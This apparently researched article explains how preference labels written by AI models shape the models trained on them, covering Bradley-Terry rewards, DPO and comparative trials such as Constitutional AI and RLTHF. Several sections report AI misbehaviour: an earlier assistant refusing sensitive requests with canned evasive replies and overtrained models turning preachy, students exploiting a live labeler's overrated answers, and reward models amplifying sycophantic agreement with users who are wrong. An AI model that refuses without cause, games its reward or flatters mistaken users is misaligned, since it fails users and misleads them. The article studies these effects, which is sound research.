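# What AI-written preference labels imprint on the models trained with them

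## How a preference label changes a model

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this later training relies on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. A *preference label* records which answer is better. The person or model that supplies the label is the *labeler*, and the model being trained is the *student*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people write the labels, and reinforcement learning pushes the student toward the kind of answer they preferred. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a second language model writes the labels instead. The company Anthropic introduced the term RLAIF in 2022 with its Constitutional AI method.

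AI labels are now common, in large part because of their price. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) puts the price of a human label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that of a label from a strong model at less than a cent. It is harder to determine what a model learns from an AI labeler. It may pick up the labeler's skill at telling right answers from wrong ones, a preference for long answers or for text that resembles the labeler's own, the labeler's values, or a trait that nobody meant to pass on. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how training uses a label.

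### One prompt, two answers

The running example in Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) comes from PRISM, a dataset of human judgments on the answers of 21 language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is, and the label marks GPT-4's answer as better than Flan-T5-XXL's. Flan-T5-XXL gives only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answers that as of its last update the president is Cyril Ramaphosa, then adds that positions change and that it is good to check a recent source.

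The winning answer has the better name in it, which is probably why it won. It is also longer, written in full sentences, and hedged. The label is a single bit for the whole answer, so one pair can't show which property mattered. Across many thousands of pairs, training picks up whichever properties correlate with winning, whether or not anyone intended them to count.

Before training on such pairs, the student has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns to reproduce given answers word by word. A preference label only ranks two existing texts, so its influence is less direct than that of SFT and depends a good deal on who wrote the two texts.

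### Four roles, often fewer models

Four jobs need doing in this kind of training. A *teacher* writes the answers that the student imitates during SFT. An *answer source* writes the two answers that go up for comparison. The labeler picks between them. When training is over, an *evaluator* measures the finished student, often by comparing its answers with those of some reference model. (*Judge* is the common word for a language model that scores or compares answers, whether for training or for measurement.)

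These need not be four different models. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 as teacher, labeler (their word is "critic") and evaluator. Their students first learned to imitate a teacher's answers on 10% of the prompts. For each remaining prompt, the researchers paired one answer from the teacher with one from the student, because such pairs gave better results than two answers from the student. GPT-4 or Claude then labeled the pairs, and the same model evaluated the finished student with the same prompt template. The researchers matched labeler and evaluator to keep their preferences from diverging, and they say that the resulting win rate measures how well a student adheres to the evaluator's preferences.

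In the runs where GPT-4 was also the teacher, it wrote the answers for imitation, wrote one answer in every pair, chose the winners and graded the outcome. If the student ends up sounding like GPT-4, it could have learned that by imitation, from GPT-4's text in the pairs, or from GPT-4's choices. If judges favor their own writing, the grade will be inflated in any of these cases. The labeler can also be the same model as the student. In one experiment in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), the model that supplied the feedback was the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model) as the student at the start of training.

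### From a label to a reward

The standard way to turn comparisons into something a student can train on is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

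If two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. A one-point lead gives an answer a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Liu and colleagues point out that the labels therefore can't determine the absolute level of a score.

A *reward model* is a network that estimates these scores. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single number. Training maximizes the probability of the observed labels by minimizing $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. The label on the South African question slightly raises the score of the Ramaphosa answer and lowers that of the Zuma answer. It also shifts the scores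 of other answers that share features with either one. If the student later writes about the president of Kenya, the reward model scores that text by the features it has learned to associate with winning.

Reinforcement learning then has the student write answers, scores them and raises the probability of those that score well. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

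Here $\pi$ is the student and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far the student's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is only accurate on text similar to what it trained on, and without a penalty the student can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

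*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one algorithm for this step. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and rates each by how its reward compares with the rest of the group. It adds the KL penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to leave out both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They began with a known exact solution to the objective above, in which the ideal student is the starting model with each answer's probability reweighted by its reward.

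$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

One can solve this equation for the reward. Up to a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt, the reward equals $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the student's probability for the answer and the starting model's. Put that into the Bradley-Terry formula and the constant cancels, which leaves a loss containing only the two models and the labeled pair:

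$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\rho_w}{\rho_l}\right)$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the student's probability for the winning answer divided by the starting model's, and $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the losing answer. Each training step of this method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. The step is larger for pairs where the student's implied reward currently ranks the loser above the winner. In experiments without this weighting, the model could degenerate into repeating single words.

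### Three places for an AI labeler

A language model's judgments can enter this machinery at three points, and the choice affects what can get through to the student.

The original method trains a reward model on AI labels and then trains the student against it with reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues remark that this is a form of distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The student learns the labeler's preferences only through the reward model's approximation of them, which may blur some and exaggerate others.

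DPO, the method Sharma and colleagues used, trains the student directly on the labels, without a reward model that could distort them. In the basic version, the pairs are fixed in advance, so the labeler can influence the student only by choosing between existing answers.

In the third arrangement, the labeler scores the student's answers during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues, who call their version direct-RLAIF, prompt a model to rate each answer from 1 to 10, average the ten possible scores weighted by the probability the model gives each, and rescale the result to run from −1 to 1. They wanted to avoid the problem of a reward model going stale, which happens because it is normally trained on the student's early answers, and the student's later answers look less and less like them. A labeler that scores answers live does not have this problem in the same form. However, it scores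 every answer the student produces during training, so the student has many more chances to find answers that the labeler overrates.

### Getting a label out of a language model

The details of how an AI label is produced matter, and Lee and colleagues describe their procedure fully. The prompt opens with instructions, either a bare request to say which answer is better or a detailed guide like the ones human annotators get. A few worked examples may follow. The text and the two candidate answers come next, followed by an ending such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers take the probabilities that the model assigns to "1" and "2" as its next word and scale them to sum to one. The result is a *soft label*, for example 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second, which preserves how strongly the model favored one answer over the other.

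Models often favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, and Lee and colleagues saw this most in their smaller labelers. They therefore had the model compare every pair of answers twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the two results. They also tried having the model first explain which answer was better, then choose one in response to a second prompt that included the explanation. This consistently brought the labels closer to human ones. Detailed instructions and worked examples helped only on some tasks.

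According to Lambert, AI judges in 2026 more commonly explain their reasoning before selecting an answer than select one without explanation. He thinks purpose-built judges are generally unnecessary, except for tasks that depend on private information, because companies already train their leading models extensively for judging. He advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and to expect that a larger operation will eventually add human labels. He also reports that companies across the industry often see their human data as a major technical advantage.

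The biggest change since the early work is the rubric, a written list of criteria for one prompt. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to questions that have no checkable answer. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Some of the rubric's ten items are hard rules, such as that the response names exactly five artifacts and that each comes from a different culture and period. Others are principles, such as using "engaging language that stimulates curiosity". A judge scores each of the student's attempts against the list, and reinforcement learning favors the highest-scoring attempts.

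A rubric reduces the influence of a judge's taste but doesn't eliminate it. Two competent judges will agree on whether there are five artifacts, but they may well differ on what is engaging. A language model also commonly writes the rubric. For example, Lambert reproduces a template for science questions that is used to prompt a model for 7 to 20 weighted items, which can cover style among other things. Some of the labeler's preferences can therefore enter through the rubric, before the labeler judges any answers.

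### Random error and steady tilt

As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human labels as "high-noise and low-bias" and AI labels as "low-noise and high-bias". The difference matters because noise and bias affect training in quite different ways.

Take noise first. Suppose that answer A is truly the better one in the sense that careful judges would pick it 80% of the time, and suppose that 20% of labels then flip at random. A now wins in

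$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

of the comparisons. The margin is smaller, and in Bradley-Terry terms the reward gap falls from $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ to $\ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75$. More labels will not restore the lost margin; they only pin down the 0.68 more exactly. But A is still ahead, and it stays ahead for any flip rate below one half.

In experiments, training tolerates a surprising amount of label noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the researchers drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. The growth trend that their theory predicts still appeared, with a slightly looser fit, and they suspect that averaging out the noise takes more samples. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that, at noise rates below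 30%, ten more points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong, but it did harm when the labels were completely random.

Noise in the labels can still make a model favor longer answers, though. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on a well-known set of human comparisons after swapping winner and loser in a growing share of pairs. Swapping 16% of the pairs halved the average reward gap between winners and losers for one network, while a larger network required 33%. As the share of swapped pairs grew from zero to half, the correlation between score and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Labels that are half swapped contain no preference for length or anything else, so this one must have come from the network itself. If a student becomes wordy after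 training on poor labels, that is therefore weak evidence that its labeler liked long answers.

A consistent bias in the labeler can reverse the order of two answers even where random flips would not. Suppose a labeler favors bullet points enough to pick the bulleted one of two equally good answers 60% of the time. This bias multiplies the odds of choosing the bulleted answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If careful judges would choose a plain answer over a slightly worse bulleted one 55% of the time, the biased labeler chooses the plain answer only 45% of the time, which reverses the order. With 20% random flips, the plain answer would still win 53% of the time. The bias reverses only those pairs where careful judges would prefer the plain answer by less than 60 to 40. If they would choose it 80% of the time, the biased labeler still does so 73% of the time. For the reversed pairs, more labels in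 a sense make matters worse, because they give the reward model stronger evidence for the wrong order.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) shows that if a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from raters whose preference has shifted by $\delta$, the overall preference shifts by $f\delta$, whatever the size of the dataset. The paper is about human raters under psychological strain, and it offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data. The arithmetic holds for any source of shift. The paper also shows that a large workforce helps little if its members' errors are correlated. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200, a correlation of 0.1 inside each group leaves the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. A single language model that labels a whole dataset is the extreme case, since every label comes from the same source and $f$ equals one.

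Randomizing the order of the two answers can turn a labeler's position bias into ordinary noise, because a labeler that leans toward whichever answer it reads first will then favor good and bad answers alike. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, errors that are more frequent when the better answer is in one position have the same effect on the training loss as errors spread evenly over both. Randomizing the order does not neutralize a preference for bullet points, because the bullet points stay with their answer in either position.

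### How a small edge becomes a habit

If labels favor bullet points 60 to 40, the mathematics of the ideal solution shows that a student trained on them can end up using bullet points much more often than it did before.

By the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeler that picks the bulleted answer 60% of the time between equals gives bullet points a reward edge of

$$\ln\!\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right) = 0.405$$

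In the ideal student, each answer's probability grows by a factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$, so the odds of a bulleted answer against an equally good plain one grow by $\exp(0.405/\beta)$. Rafailov and colleagues set the penalty strength $\beta$ to 0.1 by default, which makes this factor $\exp(4.05)$, or about 58. DPO's loss has the same ideal solution.

The following table gives the effect for three penalty strengths. Rafailov and colleagues chose the value 0.5 for a summarization task.

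| Penalty strength β | Odds of a bulleted answer multiply by | Share of bulleted answers if the student starts at 20% | Share if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 27% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36% | 69% |
| 0.1 | about 58 | 94% | 98% |

At a penalty strength of 1, a student with no initial leaning ends up with exactly the labeler's 60 to 40 split. At lower strengths, the student's preference becomes stronger than the labeler's, so a labeler that chooses bullet points six times in ten can produce a student that uses them nearly every time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that even a shift from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the reward gap, and at a penalty strength of 0.1 this would more than triple the odds that the student chooses the favored option. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) argues that mistakes in combining many people's preferences can likewise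 look minor in the reward model and become large once a student optimizes against it.

The factor of 58 depends on assumptions that real training does not meet. The reward model has to reproduce the labeler's 60% exactly on every prompt. Bulleted and plain answers have to be equal in everything else that earns reward. The student has to reach the ideal solution, which would take unlimited capacity and training.

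Actual training runs usually stop well short of this, because they make a limited number of small updates and because a reward model that has to fit many thousands of different pairs will capture any one preference imperfectly. In most pairs, the answers also differ in quality. If plain answers are more often correct on some kind of question, the reward for correctness works against the reward for bullet points. The effect also depends on how often the student already shows the behavior. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that the change in a behavior's frequency is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its share in the starting model's answers, so a behavior that the model almost never or almost always shows can change little. They also warn that under strong optimization, a few rare answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the average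 reward advantage and reverse the direction of the change.

The direction, at least, has some experimental support. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They took factual questions in which the user pushes a mistaken view, collected 64 answers to each that agree and 64 that correct the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The researchers then applied best-of-N, a simple form of optimization that samples several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more frequent on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and rarer on the rest.

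## Trials that compare AI labels with human labels

Researchers can isolate an AI labeler's effect by having people and an AI model label the same answer pairs, then training two otherwise identical student models, one on each set of labels. Any difference between the students should then come from the labels. Actual trials follow this design to varying degrees, and the earliest one changed several things besides the labels.

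### Constitutional AI

An earlier Anthropic assistant, trained on crowdworkers' judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, often shut down sensitive conversations with canned replies like "I can't answer that", because the crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. In response, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, kept human labels for helpfulness but had a language model write the harmlessness labels, guided by 16 short written principles.

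The training had two phases. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts meant to draw out harmful content. For example, it recommended an app when asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. The researchers then prompted the same model to criticize its answer against one of the principles and rewrite it. They did this four times per prompt, choosing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers together with ordinary helpful ones.

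In the second phase, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. The researchers gave both answers to a separate language model along with a principle, such as choosing the less harmful answer, and used its probabilities for "A" and "B" as a soft label. This produced 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness. The researchers combined these with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness and trained a single reward model on both sets, so over 40% of the labels used to train this early RLAIF model came from people.

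Crowdworkers then held conversations in which they chose between two models' answers at each turn. From about 18,000 of these choices, the researchers computed Elo scores, the kind of rating used to rank chess players. At a given level of helpfulness, the students trained on AI harmlessness labels scored as more harmless than those trained on human ones. The students trained on AI labels were also almost never evasive, and tended to explain their objections to a request.

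This result may not reflect better AI judgment, because the two groups of students differed in more than their labels. The AI-labeled students began reinforcement learning from the model fine-tuned on rewritten answers, while the human-labeled ones began from a plain pretrained model. More importantly, the evaluators were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The people who wrote the older human labels had no such instruction, so the evaluators marked the human-labeled students down for evasiveness that their labelers had encouraged. Bai and colleagues suspect that this is why those students' harmlessness scores fell late in training. They also used a model to predict how far a person had succeeded in goading an assistant into saying something harmful. By that measure, both groups of students became less harmful during training.

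The AI labeler's main advantage here may have been that the researchers could easily change its instructions, whereas changing what the human labels rewarded would have required collecting new ones. Overtrained student models became preachy, and one answered a question about racial superiority with "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve.

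When the labeler reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and students trained on these confident labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting every label to between 40 and 60% worked best of the settings the researchers tried. In Bradley-Terry terms, this limit caps the target reward gap for any pair at 0.405, whereas a 99% label sets a target of 4.6.

### The same pairs, labeled twice

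Lee and colleagues compared AI and human feedback directly, which they remark Constitutional AI never did. The labeler was PaLM 2 Large, a Google model from 2023, and the students and reward models all came from the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The researchers took existing human comparisons for summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on PaLM 2 Large's labels for the same dataset. Three human evaluators per item then ranked the finished students' answers. For harmless dialogue, they marked each answer separately as harmful or harmless, since many answers were equally safe.

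| Task and measure | As rated | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred over SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF preferred over SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred over RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred over SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF preferred over SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred over RLHF | 52% | 50% |
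| Harmless dialogue: SFT answers rated harmless | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: RLHF answers rated harmless | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless dialogue: RLAIF answers rated harmless | 88% | 91% |

On the first two tasks, the differences between RLAIF and RLHF are not statistically significant. The right-hand column adjusts for length, because people often favor longer answers and both trained students wrote longer summaries than the SFT model (an average of 164 characters for RLAIF and 161 for RLHF, against 132). The researchers fitted a curve that predicts the evaluators' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. For summaries, this adjustment removed more than half of the students' lead over the SFT model, but it reduced both students' leads by about the same amount, so the result of comparing AI labels with human labels did not change.

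The comparison had two flaws, though neither seems large enough to explain the overall result. For summaries, the two reward models started from different checkpoints. The researchers also relied partly on a language model's verdicts to choose which saved version of each student to send to the evaluators, so AI preferences probably influenced the student trained on human labels as well.

AI labels clearly outperformed human labels on harmlessness, 88% to 76%. The human labels came from the same Anthropic collection that Bai and colleagues describe as favoring evasion. A canned refusal would presumably count as harmless here, so evasion doesn't explain the gap. But the two trials in which AI labels beat human labels on harmlessness used the same human judgments, and there are other reasons to think those judgments were noisy.

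Combining AI and human labels didn't help. On summaries, a student whose reward model learned from both won 71% of comparisons with the SFT model, compared with 74% for a student whose reward model learned from human labels alone. The two students were close to even when compared directly. Lee and colleagues suggest that other arrangements might do better, such as training a student on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on that student's answers.

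They also read summaries by both students and noticed that the RLHF student sometimes invented plausible facts, such as stating that a poster was 20 years old when the post gave no age. The RLAIF student was sometimes less fluent, writing run-on sentences and ending several summaries with "How do I get over this?" when the post had raised no such question. Their impression that the students differed in these ways remains unconfirmed, because a blind ranking of 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence showed no significant difference.

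### What labeler agreement leaves out

Before spending money on a training run, developers often check an AI labeler by its *labeler agreement*, the share of pairs on which it picks the answer that humans picked. For summaries, PaLM 2 Large reached 78.0%, the mid-sized PaLM 2 Small 73.8%, and Extra-Small 62.7%. The students trained on these labels differed much less than the agreement rates did, which suggests that agreement is a poor measure of label quality. The smallest labeler's student won 68% of comparisons with the SFT model, against 71% for the large labeler's student, a gap that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). After the length adjustment, both students won 59%.

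Part of the explanation may be that agreement counts a 51% label and a 99% label as the same choice. Extra-Small had the strongest position bias of the three. In 56% of pairs it chose the same position in both orders, nearly always the second, so many of its averaged labels should sit close to 50/50, which hardly moves a reward model in either direction. In the agreement score, though, they count as full choices and are wrong about as often as coin flips would be. If they were exactly coin flips, Extra-Small must have agreed with people on about 79% of the remaining pairs:

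$$0.56 \times 0.5 + 0.44 \times 0.79 \approx 0.63$$

The same calculation for PaLM 2 Large, which chose by position in 18% of pairs, gives about 84%. This rough estimate suggests that where the small labeler's choices were consistent, they were nearly as good as the large one's. If so, most of the small labeler's extra errors were noise, which shrinks reward gaps without reversing them.

Another result from the same paper points the other way. The researchers trained two students on labels from PaLM 2 Large, changing only the labeling prompt. The labels from the first prompt agreed with human labels 76.1% of the time, and those from the second 78.0%. Evaluators preferred the second student's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. Against the SFT model, the first student won 63% of the time and the second 67%. A 1.9-point difference in agreement came with a four-point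 difference in win rate, while the 15-point difference between the large and small labelers came with a three-point difference. Some of this is measurement error. The student that scored 67% seems to have been trained the same way as the one that scored 71% in the main trial, so differences of three or four points between separate evaluations mean little.

The reward models' accuracy was no better a guide to which student would win. When Lee and colleagues tested the models on held-out human preferences, the one used to train the losing student scored 77.9% and the one used to train the winner scored 74.2%. On harmless dialogue, the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate than the one trained on AI labels (72.1% against 69.7%), but the student trained with it was more harmful.

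Scoring by agreement also means treating the human label as correct, so a labeler that judged better than the annotators would lose points wherever they were wrong. Earlier work on the summary dataset put agreement among people at 73 to 77%. PaLM 2 Large's 78.0% doesn't establish human parity, because the researchers calculated it only on pairs where the annotators had been confident, and these are presumably easier. Measuring agreement can probably identify a broken labeler, but among reasonably competent ones, the kind of errors matters more than the number.

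### When human labels did better

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict Lee and colleagues. It used the same Reddit summaries, along with Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. GPT-4o supplied the AI labels, and the students were three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models trained by DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each student with the SFT model on 4,000 test prompts.

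| Labels | Win rate over SFT, dialogues | Win rate over SFT, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Human, as originally collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human, after corrections by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |

The paper's main comparison for dialogue is 49.2% for AI labels against 55.7% for human labels, but the human labels had been altered. The researchers considered the datasets noisy, so they trained a reward model on the human labels and flipped every label it disagreed with. This changed 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. It amounts to having the reward model label the whole dataset, so the "human" arm in effect learned from the model's smoothed version of human opinion.

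AI labels trailed the original human labels by 1.8 points on dialogues and 0.2 on summaries. With 4,000 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the larger gap could well be luck. The trial roughly agrees with the earlier finding that the two kinds of label are about equally useful, at least as people usually collect them. It also suggests that cleaning the labels can matter more than who wrote them, since the flips raised the human-labeled student's win rate on dialogues by 4.7 points.

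The best student models in the trial came from combining AI and human labels. Xu and colleagues first train a reward model on GPT-4o's labels, then rank all pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. GPT-4o is most likely to have mislabeled the pairs at the bottom, whose labels conflict with the general pattern. The method automatically flips the labels of the lowest-ranked pairs and sends the next group to people for labeling. The next round of training uses these human labels and the AI labels that look most reliable, with each human label repeated four times so that the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh them. After several rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset.

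With human labels for only 6 to 7% of the data, this student beat the one trained entirely on human labels. Using the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs helped much less. This may explain why Lee and colleagues saw no benefit from pooling, since a human label adds little on a pair that the AI labeler already got right. A cheaper labeler, GPT-4o mini, also caught up after targeted corrections, which raised the win rate on summaries from 56.4% with its labels alone to 62.4%.

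Still, no one labeled anything new for the experiment. The "human" corrections came from the dataset that the reward model had already cleaned, and one reward model can probably reproduce another's preference labels more easily than it can reproduce people's. The method might save less human effort with live annotators, who make new mistakes and also struggle with the hard pairs.

### Which people, and with what tools

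The comparisons so far have drawn their human labels from two datasets. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one model, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, on 14 different preference datasets and averaged its scores over a range of benchmarks. Their closest comparison of human and AI labels uses AlpacaFarm, which has a human-labeled version and a GPT-4-labeled version. The model scored 56.2 after training on the human version and 56.9 after training on the GPT-4 version, which had about twice as many pairs. It had scored 56.8 before training on either, so neither dataset had much effect, and the similar scores give little evidence about how the labelers compare.

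The differences among the human datasets are more informative. Training on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote on answers from anonymous models, lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with one year's data and to 58.1 with the next year's. Ivison and colleagues infer that these volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. Labels from Anthropic's crowdworkers raised the score slightly, to 93.1. What researchers ask labelers to judge also matters. Training on 9,270 human labels that rated separate aspects of each answer worked as well overall as training on Anthropic's 158,530 simple comparisons.

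The highest score, 61.0, came from a student trained on UltraFeedback, an AI-labeled dataset that also includes ratings for separate aspects of each answer. This score is hard to attribute to the labeler because UltraFeedback also has its own prompts and answers, and better answers could raise a student's score whoever labels them.

Better tools seem to help human annotators a good deal. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a large preference dataset with a small team of trained annotators, who could use search engines and leading language models but had to make the final judgment themselves. The researchers then relabeled these "gold" pairs in four ways and counted how often the new labels matched the original ones, separately for objective pairs, where the preference is largely beyond dispute, and for subjective ones.

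| Who relabeled the pairs | Match on objective pairs | Match on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, plus similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

Language models alone scored 6 points below unaided people on objective pairs and 13 points below them on subjective ones. The high scores for the combined methods call for some caution because people using language models had also produced the gold labels. A similar process is likely to give similar answers, especially if it can consult other gold labels.

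Reward models trained on such labels give somewhat more independent evidence. When the researchers filtered a batch of new pairs with language models alone, the average score on reward-model benchmarks rose by 0.1 points. Human filtering raised the score to 2.3 points above the starting model's. In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. With notes from a language model on what a good answer should contain, they raised it by 1.1 points, and with the full set of tools, by 3.2. People working alone therefore improved the reward model only a little more than language models alone did, and most of the benefit came from combining the two.

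The advantage grew with repeated filtering. After eight rounds, the version with human guidance scored 79.0 and the fully automatic one 74.2. When the researchers also flipped the rejected pairs and put them back into the training data, the scores were 83.0 and 74.5. These are benchmark scores for reward models, and the researchers did not train a student on each version. The ranking reversed in Lee and colleagues' prompt experiment, so a better-scoring reward model may not always give a better student.

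Most of the AI labelers in these trials are also old by now. Liu and colleagues suggest that weak judges may have held back the automatic version, and cost kept them from scaling it up with the strongest reasoning models of 2025. They still found language models more efficient and reliable than their annotators on math and code. When they used their whole panel of models directly as a judge, it beat their best reward model on benchmarks of correctness (89.6 against 87.2 on one of them) but did worse at predicting human votes from Chatbot Arena (75.7 against 79.8). Stronger labelers have probably increased the advantage on questions with a right answer. Whether they have caught up on matters of taste is less clear, and there may be no single human preference to match. In the same paper, a reward model trained on a dataset of Anthropic's harmlessness and red-teaming comparisons picked the Arena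 voters' favorite only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

### Equal win rates, different students

Evaluators may prefer each of two students half the time because the students write nearly the same thing, which makes the choice close to random. Or each student may win on half of the prompts, one because it invents fewer facts and the other because it writes better sentences. Lee and colleagues report that many of the summaries were similar, but their unconfirmed impressions about invented facts and fluency would fit the second explanation.

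One could tell these cases apart by checking whether evaluators agree on individual prompts. They should split at random if the answers are nearly identical, and tend to pick the same winner if the answers have different strengths. The paper reports agreement among evaluators of 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, but that figure covers whole rankings. Those rankings could include the weaker SFT model, and evaluators could agree on its place without agreeing on anything else.

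Similar win rates against a common baseline are even weaker evidence. Suppose one student learned from AI labels to use bullet points, and another learned from human labels to flatter the user. If evaluators liked the two habits about equally, both students would beat the SFT model at similar rates. Evaluators also can't penalize what they don't notice, such as a slant that appears only on topics outside the test prompts or is too slight to see in a single answer.

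In the Constitutional AI experiments, a measure that tracked only harmful content did not capture an important difference between the two kinds of student. Training made both less harmful by that measure, but one kind learned to refuse without explanation, while the other learned to engage with the request and explain what was wrong with it. The evaluators' scores reflected this difference only because they were instructed to look for it.

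## Trials that separate the labels from the answers being labelled

Developers who adopt AI feedback usually choose a labeler that is stronger than the model whose answers the student has imitated so far. If the student then improves, it is unclear whether the feedback helped or whether any use of the stronger model would have done the same.

Zephyr, an open chat model that Hugging Face released in 2023, first learned to imitate conversations that came largely from GPT-3.5, then trained with DPO on pairs that GPT-4 had labeled. Other open models of that year followed the same pattern, because the popular imitation datasets contained a lot of GPT-3.5's text, while the newer preference datasets came with GPT-4's labels. The second stage brought large gains. But GPT-4 was also a much better model than GPT-3.5, so a fair test of feedback would also have to use answers written by GPT-4 for the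 imitation stage.

### A weak teacher and a strong labeler

Sharma and colleagues ran that test. They took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, each with an answer by GPT-3.5, and had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same prompts. They could then compare four ways of training a pretrained model:

- imitate GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts
- imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then train with DPO on GPT-4's labels for the other 90%
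- imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts
- imitate GPT-4's answers to 10% of the prompts, then train with DPO on GPT-4's labels for the other 90%

The students included versions of Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek. They imitated only 10% of the answers, but training on ten times as many had improved Llama 7B very little. In some runs, Claude replaced GPT-4. Each labeled pair contained one answer from a teacher and one from the student. The labeler was also the evaluator, and compared the finished student's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

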